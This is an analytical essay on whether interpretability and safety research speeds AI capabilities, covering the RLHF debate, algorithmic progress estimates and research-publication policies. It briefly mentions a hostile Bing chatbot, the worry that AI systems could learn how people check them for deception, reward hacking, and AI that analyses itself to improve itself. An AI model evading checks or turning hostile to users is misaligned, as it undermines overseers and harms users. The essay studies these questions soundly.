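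Later studies support the warning about benchmarks but complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models and analysed 48 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety concept, though the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main patterns held for models released before and after October 2024.

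One of their examples is BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for a new model. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues had found a low correlation for BBQ's ambiguous questions and a high one, 76.8%, for the questions that supply enough information to answer, so the result also depends on which type of question is used.

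Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks that use a language model as the judge tend to rank models alike, whatever the benchmarks are meant to measure. In one analysis, two tests' both using this kind of judge predicted a higher correlation between them, but their being meant to measure the same concept did not. Two safety tests can therefore agree because researchers score them in the same way.

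Small samples are another problem. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied tests of AI agents, including one that asks a model to tell safe from unsafe records of an agent's actions. Across their first nine models, the share of harmless records a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared with 18. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, some from the same family, so their smaller correlations deserve some caution.

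A better experiment measures a model's safety and general ability before and after applying a safety technique. Goodfire did this when it trained Gemma to make fewer false claims, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed. This rules out one kind of side effect, but it doesn't measure the ideas other people take from the work or the technique's commercial value. A model that invents fewer facts is worth more to customers even if its benchmark scores stay the same. The most important dispute about safety research and capabilities is about a technique of that kind.

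### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research and became central to chat products. It gives some idea of how large a spillover from safety work can be, though it did not come from the study of minds or of networks' internals.

People compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability that a person prefers A is

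P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that 88% of people will choose A. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks that people cannot judge without help. Colleagues applied it to language models over the next two years, and OpenAI later used it in its products. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application.

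Christiano defended the research that month in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on the harder problems of alignment until someone has built the simple solution and seen where it fails. He thought RLHF mattered less commercially than people assumed, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth the money, and that holding it back would have let unused potential build up and then led to a more abrupt jump. His "wild guess" was that his work at OpenAI up to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

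Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only important difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion in extra AI investment. He doubted that others had been about to do the same, because the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

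Two comparisons could have settled how much RLHF contributed, but neither did. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with reinforcement learning, and Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. Other commenters noted that the two might also differ in their training data, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot for its search engine Bing that was often hostile to users. Habryka took it as an example of a product without RLHF, based on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others noted that it repeated itself in a way that earlier models without RLHF did not, and thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

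### What each side assumes about timing

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than their first comments suggested once they worked through the numbers. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, so another $10 billion would increase it by 2–5%. If progress were proportional to spending, that increase would save 1 to 2.5 weeks over a year. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI and the new competitors to attract still more investment. RLHF accounts for only part of either estimate, since ChatGPT also gave the public a free and convenient way to use a language model.

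They differed more over how much a lost week matters. Christiano thought that researchers were doing little useful work on AI risk each week in 2018, and that most of the valuable work would happen once they had systems close to dangerous. On that view, having a tested method later is worth losing a week early on. Habryka worried that once large companies had committed heavily to AI, they would still be competing when the dangerous systems arrived, and would make regulation harder in the meantime.

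Another critic argued that if RLHF would have come anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and that if it wouldn't have, the work did harm. Christiano answered that almost all research matters by making things happen sooner, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. A simple formula makes the disagreement easier to see. Suppose safety researchers brought RLHF forward by m months, and each month of having it earlier was worth a to alignment and cost h through faster capabilities. The net effect is

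m(a − h)

If others would soon have invented RLHF, m is small, which shrinks the benefit and the harm equally, so this argument can't turn a harmful project into a good one. Habryka recalled that RLHF's defenders had earlier argued instead that the work might well not happen without them, and that it would do little to remove the obstacles to selling AI products.

Expert judgement is the only one of the four methods that addresses the counterfactual directly. But here the most knowledgeable expert was judging his own work, and the two estimates for ChatGPT differ severalfold. The estimates are still a useful comparison, because nothing from interpretability or neuroscience in recent years has come close to ChatGPT's commercial success. If Christiano and Habryka are even roughly right, any single finding from those fields is more likely to speed up AI progress by days or weeks than by years.

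### How fast algorithms improve

One check on that estimate is the speed at which AI improves for other reasons. Researchers measure *algorithmic progress* by how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of the same ability. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so to compare models from different years, Anson Ho and colleagues placed model abilities and benchmark difficulties on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They linked the benchmarks through models that had been tested on several of them. According to Epoch AI's summary of the paper, training a model of the same ability takes about six times less compute each year.

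Other estimates range widely. An earlier study by Ho and others found a rate of about threefold a year up to 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, including improvements made after the main stage of training. A reader replied on LessWrong that these figures depended mostly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods. The reader argued that later models could therefore match them with far less computing power even if algorithms had not improved so fast.

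If algorithms improve by a factor of R each year, a technique that cuts training compute by a factor of g is worth

t = ln g / ln R

years of ordinary progress. Hyena roughly matched a Transformer with 20% less compute, so g was 1.25. At sixfold a year that is about six and a half weeks, and across the whole range of estimates it is between 3 and 11 weeks. Mamba did about as well as Transformers twice its size. If that amounts to a twofold saving that holds at every scale, it would be worth about four and a half months at the sixfold rate. Interpretability can claim only a fraction of either, since most of what made these designs work came from elsewhere. (The calendar effect would be smaller too, because computing budgets also grow every year.)

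Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. This makes any spillover more consequential, because new ideas account for more of the difference between one year's models and the next. Kaplan also notes that pretraining loss, a common measure of progress, ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. It therefore leaves out RLHF's contribution.

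### Did the big gains come from research on minds?

Estimates of the rate don't show where the improvements came from. Gundlach and colleagues tried to attribute the improvements between 2012 and 2023 to particular innovations, using an LSTM as the baseline. They estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 training budgets. Because the individual factors multiply, they use logarithms to calculate each one's share, so a factor of 352 accounts for ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%.

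| Innovation | Factor | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Balancing model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares are uncertain. They are extrapolated from small experiments to large budgets, and the earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and others, 2024) credits the Transformer with a sevenfold gain, or only about 20% of nine years' progress. That study adds that the figure may be too low if Transformers also made it easier to use more computing power. Neither study attributes a major gain to neuroscience, cognitive modelling or interpretability.

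Google researchers designed the Transformer for machine translation, and its attention mechanism has at most a loose connection with attention in people. The second innovation, Chinchilla scaling (named after a DeepMind model), comes closest to research on understanding minds. DeepMind's researchers trained hundreds of models and measured how loss depends on the number of parameters and the amount of text. They learned something general about trained networks, but they wanted to know how to spend a training budget, and they did not need to look inside a model for that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that nobody corrected the earlier scaling rule for years partly because the mistake cost little until training runs became huge.

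Most of the smaller innovations also came from engineering. Many tokenizers, which divide text into tokens, use a method invented for compressing data. Noam Shazeer introduced SwiGLU, a widely used change to the feed-forward layers, in a 2020 paper. He offered no explanation for why it worked and credited "divine benevolence". The origin of mixture-of-experts models is less clear-cut. Two of the four researchers who proposed the idea in 1991 worked in MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences, but they presented it as a way to train networks, not as a finding about the brain.

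This calculation seems to give research on minds almost no credit, but the result depends on the starting point. An LSTM from 2012 already used backpropagation and distributed representations, which both owe something to the connectionists. Because the old and new models share these techniques, the calculation gives them no credit. Gundlach and colleagues show how strongly the choice of baseline can affect the result. As training budgets grow, the advantage of a mixture-of-experts Transformer over an LSTM increases by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer does not increase.

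The calculation also leaves out reinforcement learning, faster inference and the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to using ten times the pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up around the time of that move on three of four measures. Reinforcement learning plays a large part in training reasoning models, and some of its founding ideas came from experiments on animal learning. So the calculation may omit the largest contribution from the study of minds, which psychologists made half a century ago. Including it would add little to the contribution credited to recent brain research and interpretability.

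### "Pretty much zero"

In 2023 a LessWrong post, *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, suggested that people who enjoyed capabilities work could try to work out how modern AI systems function instead. One commenter objected that the two activities are hard to separate, because a good interpretability tool is also a good debugging tool. Another asked for one example of a substantial advance in which transparency research had been decisive, and wrote that its record showed "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone gave the Hyena architecture, which had appeared that spring, as an example.

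More than three years later, no one has convincingly answered the challenge if "decisive" means that the advance would not have happened otherwise. Research on induction heads gave the designers of H3 and Hyena a reason to test for recall, and large models now include related layers, but the feature that lasted came more from older recurrent networks.

The claim of near-zero side effects holds up less well, and whether it is true depends on what counts as transparency research. If any study of a model's internals counts, the claim is now false. Engineers learned why attention concentrates on the first token, and OpenAI and Xiaomi have both since built a remedy into released models, though engineers who wanted faster models did most of that work. If only research done for safety or science counts, the known effects are small rather than zero. They are a modest influence on the design of a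 few architectures and some gains from steering that developers could usually get in other ways.

The first commenter's point about debugging is the hardest to test. An interpretability team inside a company might discover why a training run failed, which would improve the next model. Outsiders would see no citation, and the company would have no reason to publish an ablation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved their interpretability teams towards practical problems with current models, so this kind of help is more likely now than it was in 2023. Of the four methods, only the judgement of people who work at these companies could detect it.

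## Deciding what to publish

Researchers usually have to decide whether to publish a finding long before anyone can estimate what it adds to capabilities. They can post it online, share it with people they trust or keep it to themselves. Only posting it online is irreversible. Some organisations have written rules for this decision, and safety researchers have argued about when to publish more urgently since H3 appeared.

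### Information hazards and the order of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general problem in a 2011 paper, "Information Hazards". An *information hazard*, or *infohazard*, is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguished several kinds. A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that a capable person could develop alone, such as using nuclear fission in a bomb. An *attention hazard* comes from drawing attention to information that is already public, because people who want to do harm may not know which known ideas are worth pursuing.

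AI safety researchers use "infohazard" mostly for information that speeds up dangerous AI. Others use it for information that harms whoever learns it, such as the ending of a novel they meant to read. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), asked people in July 2022 to stop using the word for information that endangers everyone. Some later posts under LessWrong's *Information hazards* tag call such information an "exfohazard".

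The policy of differential development also comes from Bostrom, who proposed it in 2002. The argument is that people will probably build most useful technologies eventually, so a society has more influence over the order in which they arrive than over whether they arrive. A vaccine, for example, is much more useful if it exists before the virus spreads. Byrnes's star ratings for brain research apply this reasoning to the choice of topic. For publication, the same reasoning means that a paper that helps capabilities can still be worth releasing if it helps safety enough to make up for it.

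### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back its larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released them in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

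In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether the comparison with computer security holds. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers. Programmers can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own.

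Physical locks are different because someone has to change them by hand. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering is an even clearer case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

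Shevlane and Dafoe turn these contrasts into a list of questions about who gains from a publication. Attackers gain if they would not otherwise have had the knowledge and can apply it. Defenders gain under the same two conditions, but only if people then work on a defence, an effective one is possible, and it can spread at a reasonable cost. The last two conditions are often hard to meet in AI. For example, criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, and nobody can send out a fix for that. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it.

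The people who gain most from a publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Insights are most useful to strong research groups, code to weaker ones, and trained weights to anyone who cannot afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe are mainly concerned with deliberate misuse, though an appendix extends the framework to careless users. The worry about interpretability is that ordinary developers who are neither malicious nor careless, like the designers of H3, will use it to reach dangerous capabilities before anyone knows how to control them. The "defence" here is a solution to alignment, which may not exist yet and which every developer would have to adopt, so publication looks worse than it does for a software flaw. But many safety researchers are in the Goldilocks zone too, because they can build on Anthropic's findings but could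 not have afforded the experiments. The largest AI companies need publications less because they can do their own interpretability research.

Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers decide whether to publish by asking what rule they would want the whole field to follow, and ignore whether another group would soon publish the same thing. Researchers often cite that possibility as a reason a paper does little harm, but if everyone publishes because someone else is about to, nobody ever holds anything back. Asking what would have happened without a paper is still the right way to measure what a past paper changed, but it is a poor basis for a shared rule.

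### MIRI's closed research

MIRI, a non-profit then based in Berkeley, restricted publication more than any other safety group. Its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to the question of how open to be about potentially dangerous AI research.

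MIRI was trying to become less confused about basic questions, such as what it means for a system to reason about the real world. Soares used two comparisons to explain why the side effects of such work are hard to predict. Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more reliable but no faster, and if MIRI's results were like that, it should publish them widely. Probability theory alone does not enable a computer to recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to the discovery of the methods that do. MIRI could not tell which its results would resemble, and thought it might take years to find out.

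The more unusual reason was secrecy's effect on the researchers' own thinking. Soares reported that he and others had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through. They said that when they met privately and agreed to share nothing outside the room, they could think more freely and discuss a wider range of ideas, leaving questions of safety for later. MIRI also thought its half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders and that explaining them would take time away from research.

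MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and other researchers would be unable to build on its results. Soares still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the non-public research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he did not blame secrecy. The failure is therefore weak evidence against the secrecy policy, though it shows that freedom to think in private was not enough for the research to succeed. It also means the policy probably prevented little harm, because the project was looking for foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent, and an unsuccessful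 attempt would have been of limited use to companies training neural networks. By 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus.

### How Conjecture keeps a secret

MIRI had announced only a default, but Conjecture, a London AI safety company, published detailed procedures in July 2022. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* covers only information that could speed up the development of AGI. The policy's five examples range from leaking code that trains networks faster to revealing that Conjecture is interested in a training technique already in the literature. In Bostrom's terms, the first is a data hazard and the last is an attention hazard.

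The policy has three levels:

- *Secret*: only people on a written list may know. The list can include outsiders.
- *Private*: members of named groups may know, such as everyone at Conjecture or at another safety organisation.
- *Public*: anyone may know.

At Conjecture, anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the default is to agree. One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to everything and settles disputes. A private project can become public only if all its members and a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture dismisses anyone, including senior leaders, who leaks a secret on purpose, but treats honest mistakes leniently.

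The lists limit how many people know a secret, because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If n people each independently keep a secret with probability p, the probability that all of them keep it is pⁿ. For 30 people, this is 74% if p is 99%, 21% if p is 95%, and 4% if p is 90%. For five people, it is 77% if p is 95%. Conjecture therefore tells employees to share information only with those who need it, preferably by speaking rather than writing.

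This takes a lot of effort, and Conjecture admits that the restrictions have drawbacks. It describes 99% of ideas as "brain food", valuable only because people share them. One reader objected that the document explains how to keep ideas secret but gives little help in deciding which ones are dangerous enough to require secrecy. Apart from the five examples, the document leaves that decision to the coordinator and the project leaders.

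### What AI companies disclose

Anthropic has described its procedure but not its criteria. By March 2023 Chris Olah, who leads its interpretability research, had said that it does not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what Anthropic regards as safe. That month a LessWrong user asked *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, and the answers about OpenAI and MIRI were partly guesses.

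Companies also withhold research to stay ahead of competitors, and outsiders often cannot tell whether the reason is competition or safety. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both as reasons for not disclosing the model's size and training method. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and would hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. A delay like this protects a company's commercial lead whether or not it improves safety.

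In 2025 and 2026, AI companies have generally withheld the designs of the best models but published much of their interpretability research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have publicly explained why their interpretability teams changed direction, and Anthropic includes some interpretability results in its safety reports. Companies that release their models' weights disclose much more about design. OpenAI's learned attention sink reached Xiaomi this way within a year, and a publication rule that covered only safety research would not have stopped it.

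### A test for each finding

In April 2023, after H3 had caused some alarm, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a way to decide what to publish. They thought there was no general answer for interpretability, so they suggested that researchers compare how easily a particular finding could advance alignment with how easily it could advance capabilities, and then decide who to share it with.

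They described three ways in which interpretability could help capabilities. A finding might directly improve a model, though they knew of no case where trying to make a network more interpretable had also made it more capable. A finding might inspire someone else's design, as induction heads had done in two recent cases. Or a tool might help engineers see sooner whether a model has learned what they wanted, and so try more ideas. They also worried that developers would train against published tests for deception, and that future AI systems might read about how people check them.

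But publication also lets more people work on alignment, brings in newcomers, helps young researchers build a reputation and exposes mistakes. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore recommended choosing from a range of audiences. The narrowest option was a document for a few trusted colleagues, followed by a specialist forum such as LessWrong, where many readers care about alignment, then a public preprint, and finally a major conference, where most readers want better models. They noted that one popular Twitter thread can spread the work beyond the chosen audience.

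They also ranked kinds of work by risk. They considered basic insights into how networks function the most dangerous, because these could change how people design and train models. They thought finding one more circuit was very safe. Techniques for detecting something in a model, such as probes, also seemed fairly safe to them because they rarely had major implications. Less than three years later, Goodfire used probes to produce training rewards with little compute. The gain has been modest so far, but the case shows that even specialists find it hard to predict how other people will use a tool.

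A few findings probably account for most of the effect, both good and bad, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the danger of publishing a major one. Hobbhahn and Chan also suspected that the more useful interpretability becomes for alignment, the more useful it will be for capabilities. If so, its effect on capabilities may have been modest so far only because it does not work very well yet.

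### Close the field, or let it grow?

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supports interpretability research but wants researchers to keep their work closed once it could significantly advance the capabilities frontier. Ideally, researchers from different organisations would form a network, share findings freely within it, and promise not to use them for capabilities. Soares concedes that the field was probably not close to such insights in 2023, that closing it would slow its growth, and that it mattered far more to stop people publishing work aimed directly at capabilities. But Soares expects that a field successful enough to make a difference will find serious capability improvements before it solves alignment, so it has to be ready to go private before it finds them.

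Neel Nanda gave a different view when Hobbhahn and Chan asked for opinions. He wants interpretability to become a large academic field and thinks barriers to sharing would be toxic to a small one. Growth will bring in people excited about capabilities, so he considers "do no harm" an unrealistic standard. He would focus on choosing good projects and building a culture that rewards understanding more than better benchmark scores. In his view, a researcher whose result would be harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. A researcher funded by MIRI reported avoiding work that seemed likely to increase risk, and therefore making the vast majority of the rest public.

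Nanda and Soares both thought the interpretability research of 2023 was fairly harmless, and both wanted the field to grow. They disagree about whether to prepare for secrecy in advance, which depends on whether a large, open field could become secretive in time. Nuclear physicists stopped publishing on fission around 1940, but there were few of them, and their governments soon enforced the silence. Interpretability researchers now work in universities, rival companies and several countries, and nobody has set up the network that Soares described.

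Nanda's advice to choose safer projects assumes that researchers can tell which projects are safer. Some doubt this, because they think alignment and capabilities draw on a single body of knowledge. One compares neural network theory to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. On this view, to detect deception reliably, researchers may need to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training. Anyone who could do that would probably also see how to build a better one. A reply to Soares goes further and argues that any effective method of steering a powerful AI is itself a powerful capability.

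Some cases support this view, since reducing hallucinations and preventing reward hacking both make a model safer and more useful. But shared knowledge does not have to help safety and capabilities equally. For example, interval arithmetic shares nearly all its mathematics with ordinary arithmetic, but only interval arithmetic guarantees a limit on the size of the error.

Others accept that the overlap is large and try to work around it. One LessWrong commenter wrote that Anthropic's broad study of Transformers had inspired new architectures, whereas the activation steering work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which aimed to understand and change a model's values, had produced a new alignment method. The commenter expected open exploration to turn up mostly things that help capabilities, because more people work on capabilities and the problems are easier. The commenter therefore advised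 studying how models represent values and reporting only what bears on that question. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (Shovelain and McKernon, 2023) similarly recommends safer topics, or safer parts of interpretability, to anyone who wants to be sure of doing more good than harm.

Two examples are weak support for a rule, and the second has become less clear-cut since other researchers used steering to improve models' reasoning. Another participant pointed out that a targeted project can only solve a problem that someone has already noticed. If the most dangerous failures of advanced AI are ones nobody has thought of, broad exploration is more likely to find them.

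The best argument against closing the field is that interpretability tools may need many users to become good. A reader who answered Soares thought that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they imagine a single insight that a small group could keep to itself. Cars, guns and programming libraries improved through thousands of small changes by people who used them and complained about them. If interpretability improves the same way, the field needs a standard software package that everyone who trains networks can use. The reader accepted that this would probably speed up capabilities. But they thought it would be better to have capabilities six months further ahead after five years, with every developer able to look inside their models, than to have slower progress without the tools.

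This argument is convincing for software and less so for ideas. A package improves as more people use it, but an explanation of how to design a more efficient Transformer doesn't become more useful for safety when more engineers read it. Someone who accepts the argument could still publish the tools and occasionally withhold an insight.

### A model of the trade-off

A simple calculation makes these disagreements easier to compare. Suppose safety researchers, at their present pace, need 20 more years to learn how to control a dangerous AI system, and developers need 10 more years to build one. A paper speeds up safety research by a fraction s and capabilities research by a fraction c. It then reduces the time during which dangerous AI exists without adequate safety by

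D = (20 − 20/(1 + s)) − (10 − 10/(1 + c))

years. The first bracket is the time saved on safety, and the second is how much sooner dangerous AI arrives. If the paper speeds up safety by 5%, safety takes 19.05 years and the saving is 0.95 years. If it also speeds up capabilities by 2%, dangerous AI arrives in 9.80 years, which costs 0.20 years. Publishing is clearly worthwhile, and it remains so until the effect on capabilities reaches about 10.5%. Other guesses about the same paper give other answers:

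| Speeds up safety by | Speeds up capabilities by | Years saved | Years lost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 0.95 | 0.20 | +0.76 |
| 5% | 10.5% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.48 | −0.28 |

Nobody has measured s or c for any paper, though there are rough guesses for c. If single findings speed up AI by days or weeks at most, as the estimates for RLHF suggest, then a c of 2%, or ten weeks, is too high for nearly all papers. A finding that brings dangerous AI one week closer has a c of about 0.2%, and it has to speed up safety research by only 0.1% to make up for it. Nobody knows how to tell whether a paper does that. Researchers can count the safety papers that cite it, but they have no agreed list of the remaining work against which to measure its contribution.

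People's guesses about s and c depend on how they picture the two fields. One argument for openness is that interpretability has so few researchers that a single result is a large share of the field's progress. A finding that saves one researcher ten years of work adds 5% to a year's work in a field that does 200 researcher-years annually, but 0.1% in one that does 10,000. The argument for secrecy is that with 50 times as many people looking for ways to improve models, someone is much more likely to find one in any given paper.

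The 20 and the 10 are guesses too, but for small effects only their ratio matters. If safety needs twice as long as capabilities, a paper can be worth publishing as long as its percentage speedup to capabilities is no more than about twice its speedup to safety. If safety needs four times as long, the limit is about four times. So in this model, researchers should accept more spillover the further behind safety is, because the same percentage speedup saves more time on a longer job.

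Soares is very pessimistic about alignment and draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks some of the work has to happen in sequence. In his example, the remaining work consists of 900 researcher-years that many people can share and four tasks that each take one person 25 years, however many others help. If AGI is 26 years away, a change that brings it two years closer is fatal even if it completes all 900 shared years at once, because the four tasks can't be finished in 24 years. In the formula, s is zero for any paper that doesn't shorten the longest task. Many people can share interpretability research, so someone who accepts this picture should expect even an excellent interpretability paper to save little time, unless they think good tools would also shorten the long tasks.

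The calculation so far compares publishing with silence, but Hobbhahn and Chan's advice adds the option of telling a few trusted people. Suppose that private circulation keeps three-fifths of the benefit to safety and only a tenth of the effect on capabilities. For the paper that speeds up safety by 5%, open publication is then better only if c is below about 4.3%, instead of 10.5%. If c is 8%, publishing openly gains 0.21 years and circulating the paper privately gains 0.50. These proportions are also invented, and the figure of a tenth depends on whether the recipients can keep a secret.

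### What secrecy costs

The documented drawbacks of secrecy come mostly from individual experiences. *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023) describes Kwa's time on a research project under Soares at MIRI. Soares withheld most of his specific ideas from the team because they were close to insights about capabilities. He thought the team could do good work without them if its members were good at research, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk. MIRI feared that a way of thinking useful for both alignment and capabilities would spread from its staff to other safety researchers and then to OpenAI. Kwa came to believe that there was too little evidence for this and that the team should have shared more.

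Conjecture's need-to-know rule risks this harm, which is greater inside a team than outside it because colleagues are the people most able to use an idea or find a mistake in it. Researchers in MIRI's closed groups had reported the opposite experience. The two accounts can both be true, since a closed group helps only the people its members trust enough to include.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a LessWrong post from October 2023, argues that the fear of helping capabilities had begun to paralyse the whole community. It lists people who avoid promising topics, do not publish, or do not start a doctorate in AI because they would have to publish. The post claims that these choices delay AI capabilities very little, while safety research gets worse, fewer of the people who build AI read it, and AI companies are left to people who don't worry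 about risk. It gives no count of such cases, and a commenter who agreed with some of its points complained of exaggeration and mockery. But Nanda also reports often meeting newcomers who are very stressed about the danger of their first project. He tells them to relax, because a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone an accidental advance in capabilities.

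The same commenter found deciding case by case "super annoying and stressful", with no way to know whether the decisions were right, but still preferred it to a blanket rule. The commenter thought silence was clearly correct for one kind of idea. If an idea is so important that anyone building AGI will have to discover it, a safety researcher can wait until someone else publishes it, and then openly discuss everything that depends on it. Waiting leaves less time for safety work, but the researcher avoids being the one who releases the idea. This reasoning treats the expectation that someone else will publish as a reason to wait, rather than as the usual excuse for publishing, and Shevlane and Dafoe's question about a rule for the whole field suits it better.

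Secrecy also makes research groups hard to judge. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a commenter asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. For projects too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested that MIRI at least report how many hours they took and whether they were still going. The commenter thought large private donors might accept less, but that members of the public had little information to judge by. Without such information, donors cannot distinguish a group with dangerous discoveries from one with no discoveries, and the group itself gets fewer warnings that its research is misguided.

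### If AI systems do the research

The 2023 debate was mostly about human researchers reading one another's papers. A few participants mentioned automated research, but none worked out what it would mean for publication. One reply to Soares suggested that an AI able to analyse its own workings could begin to improve itself. A reader of Shovelain and McKernon's post made a similar point, and preferred methods that help people understand AI to methods that help one AI understand another. Both comments are reasons to be careful about interpretability that AIs could use to understand themselves or each other, whoever reads the results.

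In the model, automation that speeds up safety and capabilities equally changes very little. If it makes both ten times as fast, safety takes two years and dangerous capability takes one. The limit on c is still about 10.5% for a paper that speeds up safety by 5%, though the time gained or lost by publishing is a tenth as long. If automation helps capabilities more, perhaps because a computer can easily check whether a new design lowers the loss, safety falls further behind and the formula allows more spillover. But people would then have less time to read a paper and act on it, so a result that takes years to become useful for safety would be worth little.

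The answers to Shevlane and Dafoe's questions also become less certain once machines can do research. A company with thousands of automated researchers might rediscover a withheld finding within days, which would make secrecy almost pointless. But it might also turn a vague published idea into a working design just as quickly, which would make publication more dangerous. A reply to Soares predicted that developers would turn to interpretability for ideas as models became too expensive for trial and error. Cheap automated experiments could remove that incentive, because a company that can test ten thousand designs has less need to understand why any of them works.
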